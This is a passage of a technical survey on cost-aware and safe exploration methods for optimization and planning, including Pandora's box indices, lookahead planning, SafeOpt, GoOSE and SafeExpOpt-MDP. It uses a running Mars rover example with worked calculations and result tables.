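Dividing value by cost became popular because it works well for the knapsack problem, where a planner packs items of different values and weights under a weight limit. On this problem, the ratio rule achieves at least half of the best possible total, provided the planner also checks the single most valuable item. Values in a knapsack add up, but the rover can settle on only one site, so a second patch worth 11 adds nothing to the first. If the rover could collect the improvement from every good patch, the ten patches would be worth 5 and the crater 4, and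 the rule would lead to the right choice.

Ignoring cost is no safer. Suppose instead that each patch has a 35% chance of being worth 20. The expected improvement from surveying one patch is then 3.5, less than the crater's 4, so a rover that chooses by expected improvement alone spends its whole budget on the crater. Surveying the patches would have gained 9.87 on average. Astudillo and colleagues prove that the loss from this rule also has no upper limit.

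A compromise called cost cooling divides each measurement's value by its cost raised to a power, which starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the budget runs out. In the original example, the rover still measures a patch first. If the result is disappointing, the power drops to 0.9 and the crater's score rises to 0.504, just above the patches' 0.5, but by then the rover has too little budget left to measure the crater.

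### Pandora's box

The second approach replaces the fixed budget with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Martin Weitzman published a simple, exact solution to this problem for independent options in 1979. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on his solution.

In Weitzman's problem, an agent faces closed boxes with unknown payoffs. It pays to open a box, may stop at any time, and keeps the best payoff it has found. Each box has an index g, the payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between keeping g and paying to open the box. If X is the payoff inside and c the cost of opening, g solves

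E[ max(X − g, 0) ] = c.

The agent opens boxes in order of their index, highest first, and stops once the best payoff found so far is at least as high as the index of every unopened box. Weitzman proved that no other plan does better on average.

The crater's index g solves 0.4(20 − g) = 10λ, so g = 20 − 25λ. A patch's index solves 0.5(11 − g) = λ, so g = 11 − 2λ. If each step deducts λ = 0.2 from the value, the crater's index is 15 and a patch's is 10.6. The rover surveys the crater first and stops if it is good. Otherwise it surveys patches until it finds one worth 11, because a patch's index of 10.6 is more than the 10 the rover already has. The rover starts with the crater if λ is below about 0.39, starts with patches if λ is between that and 0.5, and surveys nothing if λ is above 0.5.

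A price on steps controls only the average number used. The rover uses 11.2 steps on average if it starts with the crater and about two if it starts with the patches. To average exactly ten, it has to set the price at which the two plans tie and choose between them at random, starting with the crater 87% of the time. Its expected gain is then 4.13, slightly more than the 4 it can get under a hard limit, but it goes over ten steps in about 52% of runs. Xie and colleagues note that the index remains optimal for independent options under an expected budget, but only if the agent breaks ties at random with suitable probabilities.

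On smooth ground, where the sites are correlated, *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) extends the method by recomputing every index from the Gaussian process after each measurement. Suppose two sites each have a predicted worth of 8 and cost one unit of reward to survey. If the standard deviation is 5, the index is about 10.5, so the survey is worthwhile even for a rover that already has a reward of 10. If the standard deviation is 1, the index is only 7.1. Weitzman's proof doesn't apply to correlated sites, so the support for the extended index is mainly experimental. Its advantage tended to be largest on problems with many dimensions or several separate peaks.

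### When to stop paying

Xie and colleagues also use Weitzman's stopping rule. The agent updates its model after each measurement and stops when no remaining option has an expected improvement greater than its cost. This rule works whether the agent picks measurements by the Pandora's box index or by improvement per unit cost. Picking by improvement per unit cost is less dangerous here than under a hard budget, because the rover can survey a patch and still survey the crater later.

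Until the agent stops, every measurement it chooses has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost. The expected total improvement is therefore at least the expected total cost of all measurements after the first. So, on average, the quality of the agent's final choice minus its total measurement cost is at least as high as if it had stopped after one measurement. This guarantee is weak, but no rule can improve on it in general, because measurements may cost more than they could ever gain.

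The same argument turns an expected budget B into a price. Let C be the cost of the first measurement and U the expected gap between the first option's value and the best option's value. Setting

λ = U / (B − C)

keeps expected spending within B, because the priced cost of all later measurements can't exceed U on average.

This value of λ can be far too high. The rover already knows its present site, so C = 0. With U = 4.6 and a budget of ten steps, λ is 0.46. The crater's index is then 8.5, below the 10 the rover has, so the rover surveys only patches. It uses about two of its ten steps and gains 1. Xie and colleagues suggest halving λ each time the rule's stopping condition is met. Halving λ to 0.23 makes the crater worth surveying again, but a rover with a hard limit of ten steps has used at least one of them by then.

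The analysis assumes exact measurements and a correct probability model, and it requires the designer to state costs and payoffs in the same unit. Costs may be uncertain if the agent can predict their average. The rule also accounts for only the next measurement, so it would never start testing a hillside that needs two clear readings.

In experiments on random functions of eight variables, the rule came close to the best stopping time chosen in hindsight. To prevent false alarms, Xie and colleagues did not let any rule stop during the first 20 evaluations, and in eight dimensions they averaged the stopping signal over 20 more. Results were more mixed when they tuned neural networks on 35 datasets. The rule, paired with the Pandora's box index, ranked among the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 26 datasets, depending on the price. Simpler rules, including one that stops after five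 evaluations without progress, did better on two of three image datasets in another benchmark.

The rule may have done badly on some datasets partly because the agent optimized its score on validation data but was evaluated on separate test data. On those datasets, only 36% of the 20 best settings on the validation data were also among the 20 best on the test data, compared with 84% on the other datasets. A rover that surveys a site with one instrument and earns its reward with another could have the same problem.

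### A hard budget and one final choice

The Pandora's box index is related to the Gittins index, which gives each option a number based only on that option's history. When the options are independent and rewards are discounted, always choosing the option with the highest Gittins index is optimal. Guha points out that this result does not hold when the agent has a fixed number of measurements followed by a single choice.

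The two hillsides below show why. The first needs two clear readings before the rover may enter, and the pair of tests is worth 0.642 per remaining step. On the second, one test is enough to decide whether to enter, and it is worth 0.3. With one test left, the rover should test the second hillside, since one reading on the first can't lead to entry. With two left, it should start on the first. An index that ignores how many tests remain ranks the hillsides the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Discounting avoids this problem because the agent never gets closer to a deadline, and a penalty per test avoids it because earlier tests don't limit how many the agent can still run.

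Guha judges a plan against the best that any plan could do with the same budget, because perfect information is often an unfair standard. Suppose there are 200 sites, each with a 1 in 200 chance of being valuable, and the agent can check 100. It ends up with a valuable site about 40% of the time, even if it plans perfectly, while an agent that knew everything would succeed 63% of the time. No planning can close that gap. (The 40% includes a small chance of picking a valuable site unchecked after 100 failures, which a safe rover could not do.)

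Guha's first algorithm gives each option its own plan for when to measure it, when to give up on it and when to select it. It relaxes the problem by requiring the plans to meet the limits only on average, so that the expected number of selections and the expected share of the budget used together total at most two. The best such plans are found by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The agent then runs the plans one after another, starting with those that offer the most reward for their share of the two limits, until one selects its option or the budget runs out. This always achieves at least 43% of the best possible value, while an earlier algorithm guaranteed a third. A second algorithm limits each option to a short series of measurements and approaches 63% if the achievable value is not too small for the size of the budget.

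The same method gives an upper bound on how much further measurements could add, so the agent can stop when that bound is small. In one of Guha's examples, the agent has an option worth 0.6, and each of 10,000 others has a 0.1% chance of being worth 1. The agent can make 1,000 more measurements but only ten moves between options. Perfect information would add about 0.4, but ten moves can add at most 0.004, so the agent may as well stop. Guha gives a similar bound for when total distance is limited. All of these guarantees assume independent options, so they do not cover smooth terrain.

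### Looking a few measurements ahead

Lookahead can handle correlated sites because the planner updates the whole model after every simulated reading. It also avoids both mistakes from the crater examples. When the planner simulates two surveys within the ten-step budget, it values starting with a patch at 0.75 and the crater at 4, so it picks the crater. When each patch has a 35% chance of being worth 20, two patches are worth 5.78, so the planner starts with a patch.

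Astudillo and colleagues' planner assigns no value to simulated measurements that would exceed the budget. It learns costs as well as values, so it may choose a measurement partly because the result would show whether costs in that region are low. When planning four measurements ahead, it generally matched or outperformed the simpler rules on eight test problems. Choosing each measurement took between 42 seconds and 7 minutes, which is reasonable when a measurement takes hours.

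*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies lookahead to experiments run to learn about unknown quantities. Its method, COPEx, can handle a total budget and a limit on how much the setup may change from one experiment to the next, similar to a limit on how far a rover can drive between readings.

Before the mission, COPEx trains two neural networks on simulated experiments. One takes a set of data and returns updated beliefs about the unknowns. The other suggests informative experiments, without regard to any limits. Each decision then takes five steps:

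1. The planner records the data so far, the last experiment and the remaining budget.
2. It starts a tree with a candidate for the next experiment and draws one or more possible outcomes from its current beliefs.
3. For each outcome it updates the beliefs and the budget, adds a follow-up experiment, and repeats this to a chosen depth.
4. It adjusts all the experiments in the tree together to maximize the average information gained, while keeping each one within the limits. The second network supplies the starting point.
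5. It carries out only the first experiment, observes the real outcome and plans again.

In step 4, the planner holds the random draws fixed. Changing an experiment then changes the simulated outcomes predictably, so an ordinary optimizer can improve the whole tree at once. With two outcomes per experiment, a tree that looks three experiments ahead contains 15 experiments, and one that looks ten ahead contains 2,047.

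Guo and colleagues tested the method on a survey in which a person compares two baskets of goods. Large changes between questions confuse people, so the budget limited the total change over the whole survey. The table gives the information gained, averaged over 100 runs.

| Experiments simulated beyond the next one | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (myopic) | 5.26 | 6.12 |
| One | 7.03 | 7.47 |
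| Three | 6.36 | 6.94 |

Looking one experiment ahead clearly helped. Looking three ahead did worse than looking one ahead, though the margins of error overlap. Guo and colleagues suspect that small errors in the belief network build up as the planner applies the network to its own simulated data. A rover planner that uses a Gaussian process would not have this problem, but errors in its terrain model could build up in the same way.

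In another set of tests, COPEx had to learn a function when measurements in some regions used more of the budget than measurements in others. When the budget allowed about ten measurements, deeper lookahead gave more accurate predictions on all three functions. When it allowed about 20, the myopic version did just as well. With a long budget, the limit is beyond the reach of a three-measurement lookahead until the last few steps, so the planner behaves for most of the run as if it had no budget.

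Astudillo and colleagues use a "fantasy" budget to make the planner weigh costs from the start. A quick rule, cost cooling, first simulates as many measurements as the planner can look ahead. The total cost of these simulated measurements becomes the planner's budget, unless the real remaining budget is smaller. Once the planner has used that amount, it computes a new budget. For example, if four simulated measurements take 12 steps, a rover with 100 steps left looks for the best way to use 12 steps in at most four measurements.

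However, the fantasy budget depends on the quick rule's choices. Suppose the rover from the first example has 100 steps and plans two surveys ahead. In half the simulations, the first patch turns out poor and the quick rule tries another, which gives a fantasy budget of two steps. The crater survey then doesn't fit, although the rover has plenty of steps for it. This only delays the survey when the rover has 100 steps, but would rule it out if the rover had 11. Guo and colleagues recommend the fantasy budget for long runs but do not test it with COPEx.

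### Safe measurements and safe choices

None of the methods so far learns which measurements are safe. Assigning a higher cost to a dangerous measurement doesn't rule it out, since a large enough gain can still justify it. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) notes that its own method discourages the agent from certain actions but does not forbid them.

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a trial that must find the best of several drugs without giving anyone a toxic dose. Each drug starts at a low dose known to be safe, and both its effect and its toxicity rise with the dose. The best drug is the one with the strongest effect at its highest safe dose.

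In the simpler version, effect and toxicity are proportional to the dose. Suppose the toxicity limit is 1 and the data put a drug's toxicity between 0.4 and 0.6 per unit of dose. Doses up to 1/0.6, or 1.67, are certainly safe, and the highest safe dose is at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the effect is between 0.8 and 1 per unit, the drug's best safe effect lies between 1.33 and 2.5. The trial can drop any other drug whose best safe effect is at most 1.2, which is below 1.33. It then gives each remaining drug at the highest dose known to be safe, uses the results to narrow the ranges, and repeats until one drug is left.

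When every drug has a toxic dose within the available range, the number of samples nearly matches a lower bound that applies even to an agent allowed to use every safe dose from the start. Having to certify a dose as safe before using it therefore adds little to the number of samples when the drugs are hard to tell apart. A large part of the samples still goes to finding the safety limits, because a drug's highest safe dose determines how good it can be.

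If the designer knows only that effect and toxicity rise smoothly with dose, testing safe doses may not be enough to rule out a drug, because its effect could rise sharply just below the limit. The trial may then have to test a dose slightly above the limit. Wang and colleagues allow a small margin for this, and a smaller margin requires more samples. In simulated trials with 3 to 20 drugs, their method needed about half as many samples as SafeOpt. Their method for the simpler version also needed fewer samples than SafeOpt, possibly because SafeOpt used samples to find the highest safe dose of inferior drugs. SafeOpt has no stopping rule, so both comparisons depend partly on the rule that Wang and colleagues chose for it.

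The trial runs until it reaches the required confidence level, not until a budget runs out. A designer with a fixed budget could still stop it early and choose the drug with the best estimated effect at a certified dose. That drug would be safe at that dose but might not be the best one.

*Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed budget but checks safety later. It considers a company testing many new versions of a website on several measures, such as revenue and safety. The method splits the exploration budget into rounds and drops the weaker versions after each round, giving more samples to versions and measures with noisier results. The company then tests the winner against the current version in a separate trial and adopts it only if it does better on every measure. The chance of sending the wrong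 version to the trial falls exponentially as the exploration budget grows. However, users see unsafe versions during exploration, which may be acceptable when testing a page layout but not when driving a rover on a slope.

| Method | Limit on spending | Are all measurements safe? | Is the final choice safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | price, or budget on average | no | no |
| Guha | hard budget | no | no |
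| Astudillo and colleagues | hard budget | no | no |
| COPEx | hard budget | only for limits known in advance | makes no final choice |
| Wang and colleagues | none; runs until confident | yes, with high probability, apart from the small margin | yes, at a certified dose |
| Zhang and colleagues | hard budget for exploration | no | checked in a separate trial |

A rover could make any of the first four methods safer by measuring only within its certified safe set. With the Pandora's box index, some boxes would then stay locked until readings elsewhere certified them. Weitzman's proof doesn't cover locked boxes, and the index for an expander doesn't include the value of the sites it might unlock.

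Lookahead suits this problem better. The planner can recompute the certified set after each simulated reading and let the next simulated measurement use any new ground. The rover may drive there only after real readings certify it. The value of an expander then includes what it could open, but only within the number of measurements the planner simulates. If a valuable site lies behind four patches that the rover must certify one after another, a planner that simulates two measurements does not count that site's value.

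## Choosing which uncertain states to check

A planner that simulated every chain of readings would find the valuable site behind four uncertain patches, but it would take too long on a map with thousands of patches. Most safe explorers instead compute a quick score for every certified state and take the next reading where the score is highest. The right score depends on whether the rover needs to know about all the ground it could ever use or only the ground its current task requires.

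### Mapping everything or only what the task needs

Several methods explore safety before seeking reward. StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, expands its certified set as far as it can and then looks for the best decision. Murali and colleagues' CoLSAFE-MDP does the same on a map. Its agent goes from expander to expander, and when it finds no more, it measures the certified state with the greatest uncertainty. It starts seeking reward once its uncertainty is below a chosen bound everywhere in the certified set. Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP also explores safety first but can end that phase early.

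A full map is most useful when the rover's operators don't yet know which targets they will choose. Suppose that mapping all the safe ground around the landing site takes 40 steps, and checking the way to any one target takes eight. For a single target, the selective check saves 32 steps. With more than five targets on separate routes, the full map takes less time. If the routes overlap, readings for one target can be reused for the next, so selective checking remains faster for a larger number of targets. A finished map also helps with urgent requests. If the operators want a picture of a dust devil within five steps, a rover that needs eight steps to check the route will miss it.

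On the other hand, a rover with 30 steps left can't finish the map, and one with 50 steps left would have only ten to use it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) object in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that full mapping treats the size of the safe set as if it were the goal. In one of their examples, StageOpt keeps taking readings along the edge of the safe set although the best decision, well inside, is already known to be safe. Wendl and colleagues add that the agent first has to learn a way of behaving that it uses only for exploration and then discards.

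### Information about safety

SafeOpt chooses readings by how uncertain g is at the place where the rover takes them, but the readings are needed to determine whether other places are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISE, a method that scores a reading by how much it would reveal about those other places.

Let p be the probability, under the Gaussian process, that a state z is safe. The entropy

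H(z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures the doubt about z in bits. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information that a reading at x gives about z is the entropy of z now, minus its average entropy after the reading. ISE searches over every certified x and every z on the map for the pair with the most information, and measures at that x. Averaging over all possible readings has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close, bell-shaped approximation that does.

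In the row of five patches, state 3 has a 94% chance of being safe, so its entropy is 0.32 bits. An exact reading at state 2 would lower the entropy to 0.23 bits on average, a gain of 0.09 bits.

The approach differs most from SafeOpt's when some readings are noisier than others. Suppose the rover can measure on bedrock or on loose sand, and each borders a patch with a 50% chance of being safe. The correlation between the values of g on either side of the border is 0.8. The standard deviation of the prediction is 3° on bedrock and 3.5° on sand, and the sensor's error is 1° on bedrock and 6° on sand. SafeOpt would measure on sand because the prediction there is more uncertain. But a reading on bedrock gives 0.33 bits of information about whether the neighboring patch is safe, and a reading on sand gives only 0.08.

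Bottero and colleagues ran ISE on functions of nine and ten variables with more sensor noise in one half of the space than in the other. Over 70 runs, ISE certified better decisions than StageOpt's rule did in the same number of trials. On 100 random functions of two variables with even noise, ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt did with any value of the constant L that they tried. But it did no better than a simple rule that finds expanders with the Gaussian process instead of L. So when the noise is even, ISE's gain over StageOpt seems to come mainly from dropping L.

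A reading can also give more information about safety but have a lower chance of certifying a state. The reading on bedrock gives nearly four times as many bits as the one at state 2. But if the rover needs its lower bound, with √β = 2, to clear the threshold, the bedrock reading has only about a 4% chance of certifying its neighbor, while the reading at state 2 has a 55% chance of certifying state 3. A patch with even odds of being safe needs much more evidence before the rover may enter, and half the time it will turn out to be unsafe. Learning this saves later readings but doesn't give the rover anywhere new to go. If both patches offer the same reward, a rover with time for only one reading should take it at state 2. With time for many, it can start with the most informative one.

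### Adding reward to the information

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) extends ISE to finding the best safe decision. For each certified decision, the agent computes how much a trial would reveal about the safety of other decisions and how much about the best value it can safely reach. The decision's score is the larger of the two. At first, trials near the edge of the certified set are usually informative about both. Once it no longer seems that the optimum could be near the edge, the agent's only reason to run trials there is to learn about safety.

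To see whether the agent needs that reason, Bottero and colleagues also tested the reward score alone, restricted to certified decisions, on 50 random problems. When a single function determined both safety and reward, this simpler rule did about as well as the full method and SafeOpt. When the two functions were independent, it did very poorly, while the other two still performed similarly to each other. Like the greedy rule in SafeOpt's tests, it ignored unrewarding decisions near the edge.

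On a finite set of decisions, the full method provably finds the best decision it can safely reach, to any chosen accuracy. Bottero and colleagues note that the agent usually doesn't need the whole safe region to find that decision, particularly if the optimum is far from the edge. They also acknowledge that comparing the two scores works best when reward and safety have the same scale. Slope in degrees and scientific worth have no natural common scale, so a rover's designers would have to choose one.

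*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter et al., 2024) uses reward to decide which readings are worth taking. Its method can choose the safe reading that reveals most about the decisions that could still be best. A decision is ruled out when the top of its reward interval falls below a reward the agent can already count on. The rover would then take no readings just to learn about a barren patch, even if the patch's safety were uncertain. This agrees with the rule that information has value only if it can change a decision. But the method doesn't account for how much better the remaining candidates might be, or how much time the rover would have left to benefit from the improvement.

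### Checking the way to a target

Turchetta and colleagues go further and let an ordinary planner choose where to go. Their algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), only checks whether the agent can safely do what the planner proposes. The planner can be any existing method that ignores safety, so designers don't need to invent a safe version of each one. GoOSE works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a target from the optimistic safe set.
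2. If the target is in the certified set, the agent goes there and observes its reward.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by how much they would help the agent reach the target. One option is to rank them by the cost of the cheapest path from each state to the target, through ground that may be safe.
4. It goes down the ranking until it reaches a state that one favorable reading on certified ground could certify. Several certified states may offer such a reading, and the agent measures the most uncertain of them. It skips any whose value it already knows to within a chosen accuracy ε.
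5. It updates both sets. If the target is now certified, the agent goes there. If readings of accuracy ε could no longer certify the target, GoOSE removes it and the planner proposes another. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 3.

Suppose the best samples in the row of five states might be at state 4. The planner proposes state 4, so that state ranks first. The rover measures state 2, because a reading there of 18.2, the top of state 2's interval, would certify both states 3 and 4. The chance of a reading high enough to certify both is 9%. If the reading certifies only state 3, the rover can measure there next. If the best samples were at state 2 instead, the rover would go straight there without taking any safety readings.

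If the ranking treats all uncertain states alike, GoOSE chooses readings as SafeMDP does and maps everything. Any other ranking keeps the same worst-case guarantee. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and the number of safety readings stays below a bound large enough for a full map. Apart from those readings, the agent ends up making the decisions the planner would have made if it had known the safe set from the start.

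In practice GoOSE usually needs far fewer readings than the bound allows. Turchetta and colleagues tested it on finding the shortest safe path between two points on 800 random maps, where SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many readings. On larger maps of terrain from 16 locations on Mars, with four pairs of start and target at each, GoOSE found a first path with 30% of SafeMDP's readings and 12.7% of its exploration cost. GoOSE also converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt when searching for the best value of a random function. The difference was larger with two variables than with one, because the safe region then has a longer edge and more of that edge is irrelevant.

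The savings depend on which states the planner chooses to check. A planner such as GoOSE, which heads for the most rewarding state that might be safe, doesn't account for how likely that state is to be safe or how many readings it will take to find out. If the best site on the map has a 1% chance of being safe, GoOSE will work towards it until either the readings show whether it is safe or the rover runs out of time.

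In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) adapt GoOSE's choice of readings to robots that may skid or slip. A state joins the certified set only if every place where the robot might end up on the way is safe and has a safe way back. The robot plans as if each move has its most likely result, and plans again when a slip would take it off certified ground. On continuous terrain, they drop the requirement of a safe way back to keep the computation manageable. The robot should still avoid unsafe ground, but it may be unable to finish its task.

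### Best case minus worst case

SafeExpOpt-MDP decides for itself whether uncertain ground is worth exploring. Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, have the agent solve two planning problems at every step. The optimistic one treats all uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic one treats them all as unsafe. Let J_opt(s) and J_pess(s) be the most reward that the agent could collect from state s over the next N steps in each case. The agent then moves to the certified state with the highest value of

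J_pess(s) + η (J_opt(s) − J_pess(s)),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. It observes the reward and safety there, updates its model and solves both problems again. The gap in parentheses is the value it places on exploring for safety. If uncertain ground could not improve the agent's best route, the gap is zero and the agent has no reason to explore it. Both values also include a bonus for visiting states whose reward the agent does not know well.

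Wachi and colleagues compared this with Moldovan and Abbeel's method and SafeMDP on 100 random grids of 30 by 30 states. Each run lasted 100 steps, with η = 0.5. Rewards are fractions of what an agent with full knowledge earned.

| Method | Reward | Share of grid explored |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 7.4% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 | 8.6% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 10.6% |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | – |

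SafeExpOpt-MDP earned the most reward and explored the least, but the differences are small. Rewards varied by about 0.2 from grid to grid, so with 100 grids, chance could explain its lead of 0.034 over Moldovan and Abbeel's method, though its lead over SafeMDP is more convincing.

The differences were larger in two simulations on real Martian terrain. The first covered 40 by 30 meters in steps of one meter, and the second covered a 1.75-kilometer square near Holden Crater in steps of 25 meters. In both, slopes over 25° were unsafe, and the rover earned one unit for each step inside a region of scientific interest.

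| Method | Reward, first site | Explored, first site | Reward, second site | Explored, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 36 | 5.3% | 67 | 11.8% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 5.8% | 45 | 12.9% |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 6.7% | 0 | 15.3% |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | – | 78 | – |
| Safety and reward known | 63 | – | 458 | – |

SafeMDP was bound to do badly here because it doesn't seek reward. The last two rows show that most of the loss at the second site came from not knowing where the region of interest was. Even a rover that knew exactly which ground was safe earned only 78 of a possible 458. Until SafeExpOpt-MDP's rover found the region, all directions looked equally good, so the rover moved at random. Better choices about safety could have added at most about 11 units.

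Turchetta and colleagues included SafeExpOpt-MDP in their own Mars experiment and penalized it for being far from the target. The figures below are percentages of SafeMDP's results.

| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Exploration cost | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed fewer readings, but SafeExpOpt-MDP had a far lower exploration cost because its score includes the cost the agent incurs along the way. SafeExpOpt-MDP is the better choice for a rover that has a fast enough processor and whose exploration cost comes mainly from driving. Unlike GoOSE, however, it is not guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving lower priority to states far from the agent, which should reduce GoOSE's exploration cost.

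### What the gap leaves out

The hillside from the scanning example shows a problem with the gap. Known ground earns 1 per step, and the hillside earns 3 if it is safe. With 20 steps left, the optimistic value is 60 and the pessimistic value is 20, so the gap is 40. This is true whether the hillside has a 40% chance of being safe or a 1% chance. The net value of a perfect four-step scan, from the break-even calculation, is very different in the two cases:

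- at 40%, 16 × 1.8 − 20 = +8.8
- at 1%, 16 × 1.02 − 20 = −3.68

The weight η can partly correct this. With η = 0.4, the weighted gap is 16, which is what a free and instant scan would be worth if the hillside had a 40% chance of being safe. But the hillside with a 1% chance also gets 16, although a free and instant scan of it would be worth 0.4, so a single weight can't be right for both. The same problem arises with a single patch and a route across five patches, if each patch has an independent 80% chance of being safe. The optimistic value of the route assumes that all five patches are safe, which has a probability of only 33%.

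A designer could replace η with each site's probability of being safe, but the score would still omit the time spent scanning. Four steps of scanning reduce the expected reward by 7.2 for the first hillside and 4.08 for the second. To match the true net values, η would have to be 0.22 for the first and −0.092 for the second, but η can't be negative. It would also have to change during the mission, because with nine steps left, scanning the first hillside has a net value of zero, so η should be zero there. Wachi and colleagues kept η at 0.5 throughout and discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so their score would be almost the same with 50 steps left as with 100.

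The gap is more reliable as an upper bound. The best possible plan can't earn more than the optimistic value or less than the pessimistic one, so learning more about safety can't add more than the gap between them. If a site would earn at most 0.1 more per step than known ground, the gap with 20 steps left is at most 2. A four-step scan gives up 4 units of reward, so the rover can rule out the scan without estimating the probability that the site is safe.

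### Three sites and 20 steps

Suppose the rover has 20 steps left and can scan any of three sites perfectly, with each scan taking four steps. Site C is the original hillside.

| Site | Chance of being safe | Extra reward per step | Information from a scan | Gap | Net value of a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 1.00 bit | 4 | −2.4 |
| B | 1% | 6 | 0.08 bits | 120 | −3.04 |
| C | 40% | 2 | 0.97 bits | 40 | +8.8 |

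A rule that maximizes information about safety would scan site A first. Choosing by the gap would lead to site B first, as would GoOSE if its planner heads for the best site that might be safe. Only site C is worth scanning. Scanning site A before site C reduces the rover's expected gain over staying put from 8.8 to about 2.3, and starting with site B reduces it to about 2.5.

With 200 steps left, the rover could scan all three sites, and the order would change its expected reward by less than 2%. Most guarantees for these rules concern what the agent will eventually find, and over a long enough run, scanning in the wrong order does little harm. The first choice matters most when little time is left, so the rover should then use even rough estimates of the probability, the extra reward and the scan time. The information score and the gap can still help by narrowing a large map to a few sites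 where the full calculation is practical.

### Exploring while seeking reward

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, does without a separate choice of states to check. It plans whole sequences of actions in a learned model of the environment, and maximizes

reward + λ × uncertainty about where the actions lead,

added up over the sequence, with later steps discounted. The weight λ has one part for learning about reward and another for expanding the range of safe behavior. The agent takes a detour through unfamiliar conditions when the bonus is larger than the reward it gives up.

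SOOPER also uses the conservative fallback policy to prevent plans from relying on unsafe behavior. If an action would trigger the fallback policy in reality, the simulated sequence ends there. The agent then gets credit only for a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would earn. This encourages the agent to look for behavior that outperforms the fallback and stays within the safety budget.

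Because SOOPER never ignores reward, Wendl and colleagues could prove that the total reward it loses during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. In five simulated control tasks, SOOPER stayed within its safety budget throughout training, and no other method that did so earned clearly more. On a real remote-controlled race car, it ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy, again without exceeding the budget.

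But the bonus rewards uncertainty even when resolving it couldn't change a decision. It also doesn't decrease as a deadline approaches, so a rover's designers would have to reduce λ themselves. And SOOPER learns over many episodes, with a reset after each one, while a rover has to learn from a single run without resets. Wendl and colleagues list learning in that setting as an open problem.

Other recent work keeps SafeOpt's rule for choosing measurements but changes how the agent judges safety. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still picks the most uncertain of the expanders and possible best decisions. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) do the same in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, but they define safety by comparison. In a medical trial, for example, a new treatment must not do much worse than standard care would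 have done for the same patient. Nobody observes the outcome that standard care would have produced, so the method estimates an upper limit for it from earlier data.

Those data go out of date if the patients gradually change. When this happens, Avery and colleagues' method gives standard care at every other step to keep the estimate current. A trial with 100 steps then has only 50 for new treatments. A planner that ranked those treatments as if it had all 100 steps would start tests it could not finish.

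## Counting travel time and measuring along a path

A rover also uses up time on the way to its measurements. Suppose it has to drive six steps from known ground before it can scan the hillside from the earlier example. It collects no samples while driving. If the hillside is safe, it can enter at once, and if not, it has to drive the six steps back. With T steps left, it expects to earn

0.4 × 3(T − 10) + 0.6(T − 16) = 1.8T − 21.6,

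compared with T if it stays where it is. The scan now pays only with more than 27 steps left, three times the break-even point for a scan that needs no driving. A plan that counted the scan but not the drive would still send the rover out with 20 steps left, and it would earn 14.4 instead of 20.

### Long drives between readings

Turchetta and colleagues index moves and measurements separately in SafeMDP, their mapping algorithm, and note that there are typically many more moves. In each round, SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval. The rover drives there by the shortest path through certified states and takes a reading, which SafeMDP uses to update its model. The algorithm stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy.

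Distance plays no part in the choice of expander. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that this choice gains the most knowledge from each reading but can lead to long paths between readings. Suppose the certified set has two promising edges, 40 steps apart. A reading at one edge reduces the uncertainty there, which can make the other edge the most uncertain place on the map. If the rover alternates between them, ten readings take 360 steps. If it takes five readings at one edge and then five at the other, it travels only 40 steps between them. SafeMDP's finite-time guarantee still allows the rover to alternate, because it limits the number of readings, not the number of moves.

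Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data for a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, divided into one-meter squares. A rover can drive down some slopes that it can't climb, so whether a move is safe depends on its direction. They therefore treated each move as a separate state that SafeMDP could certify as safe. The rover started on fairly level ground between a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action.

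| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| No preference for expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No test for a way back | soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

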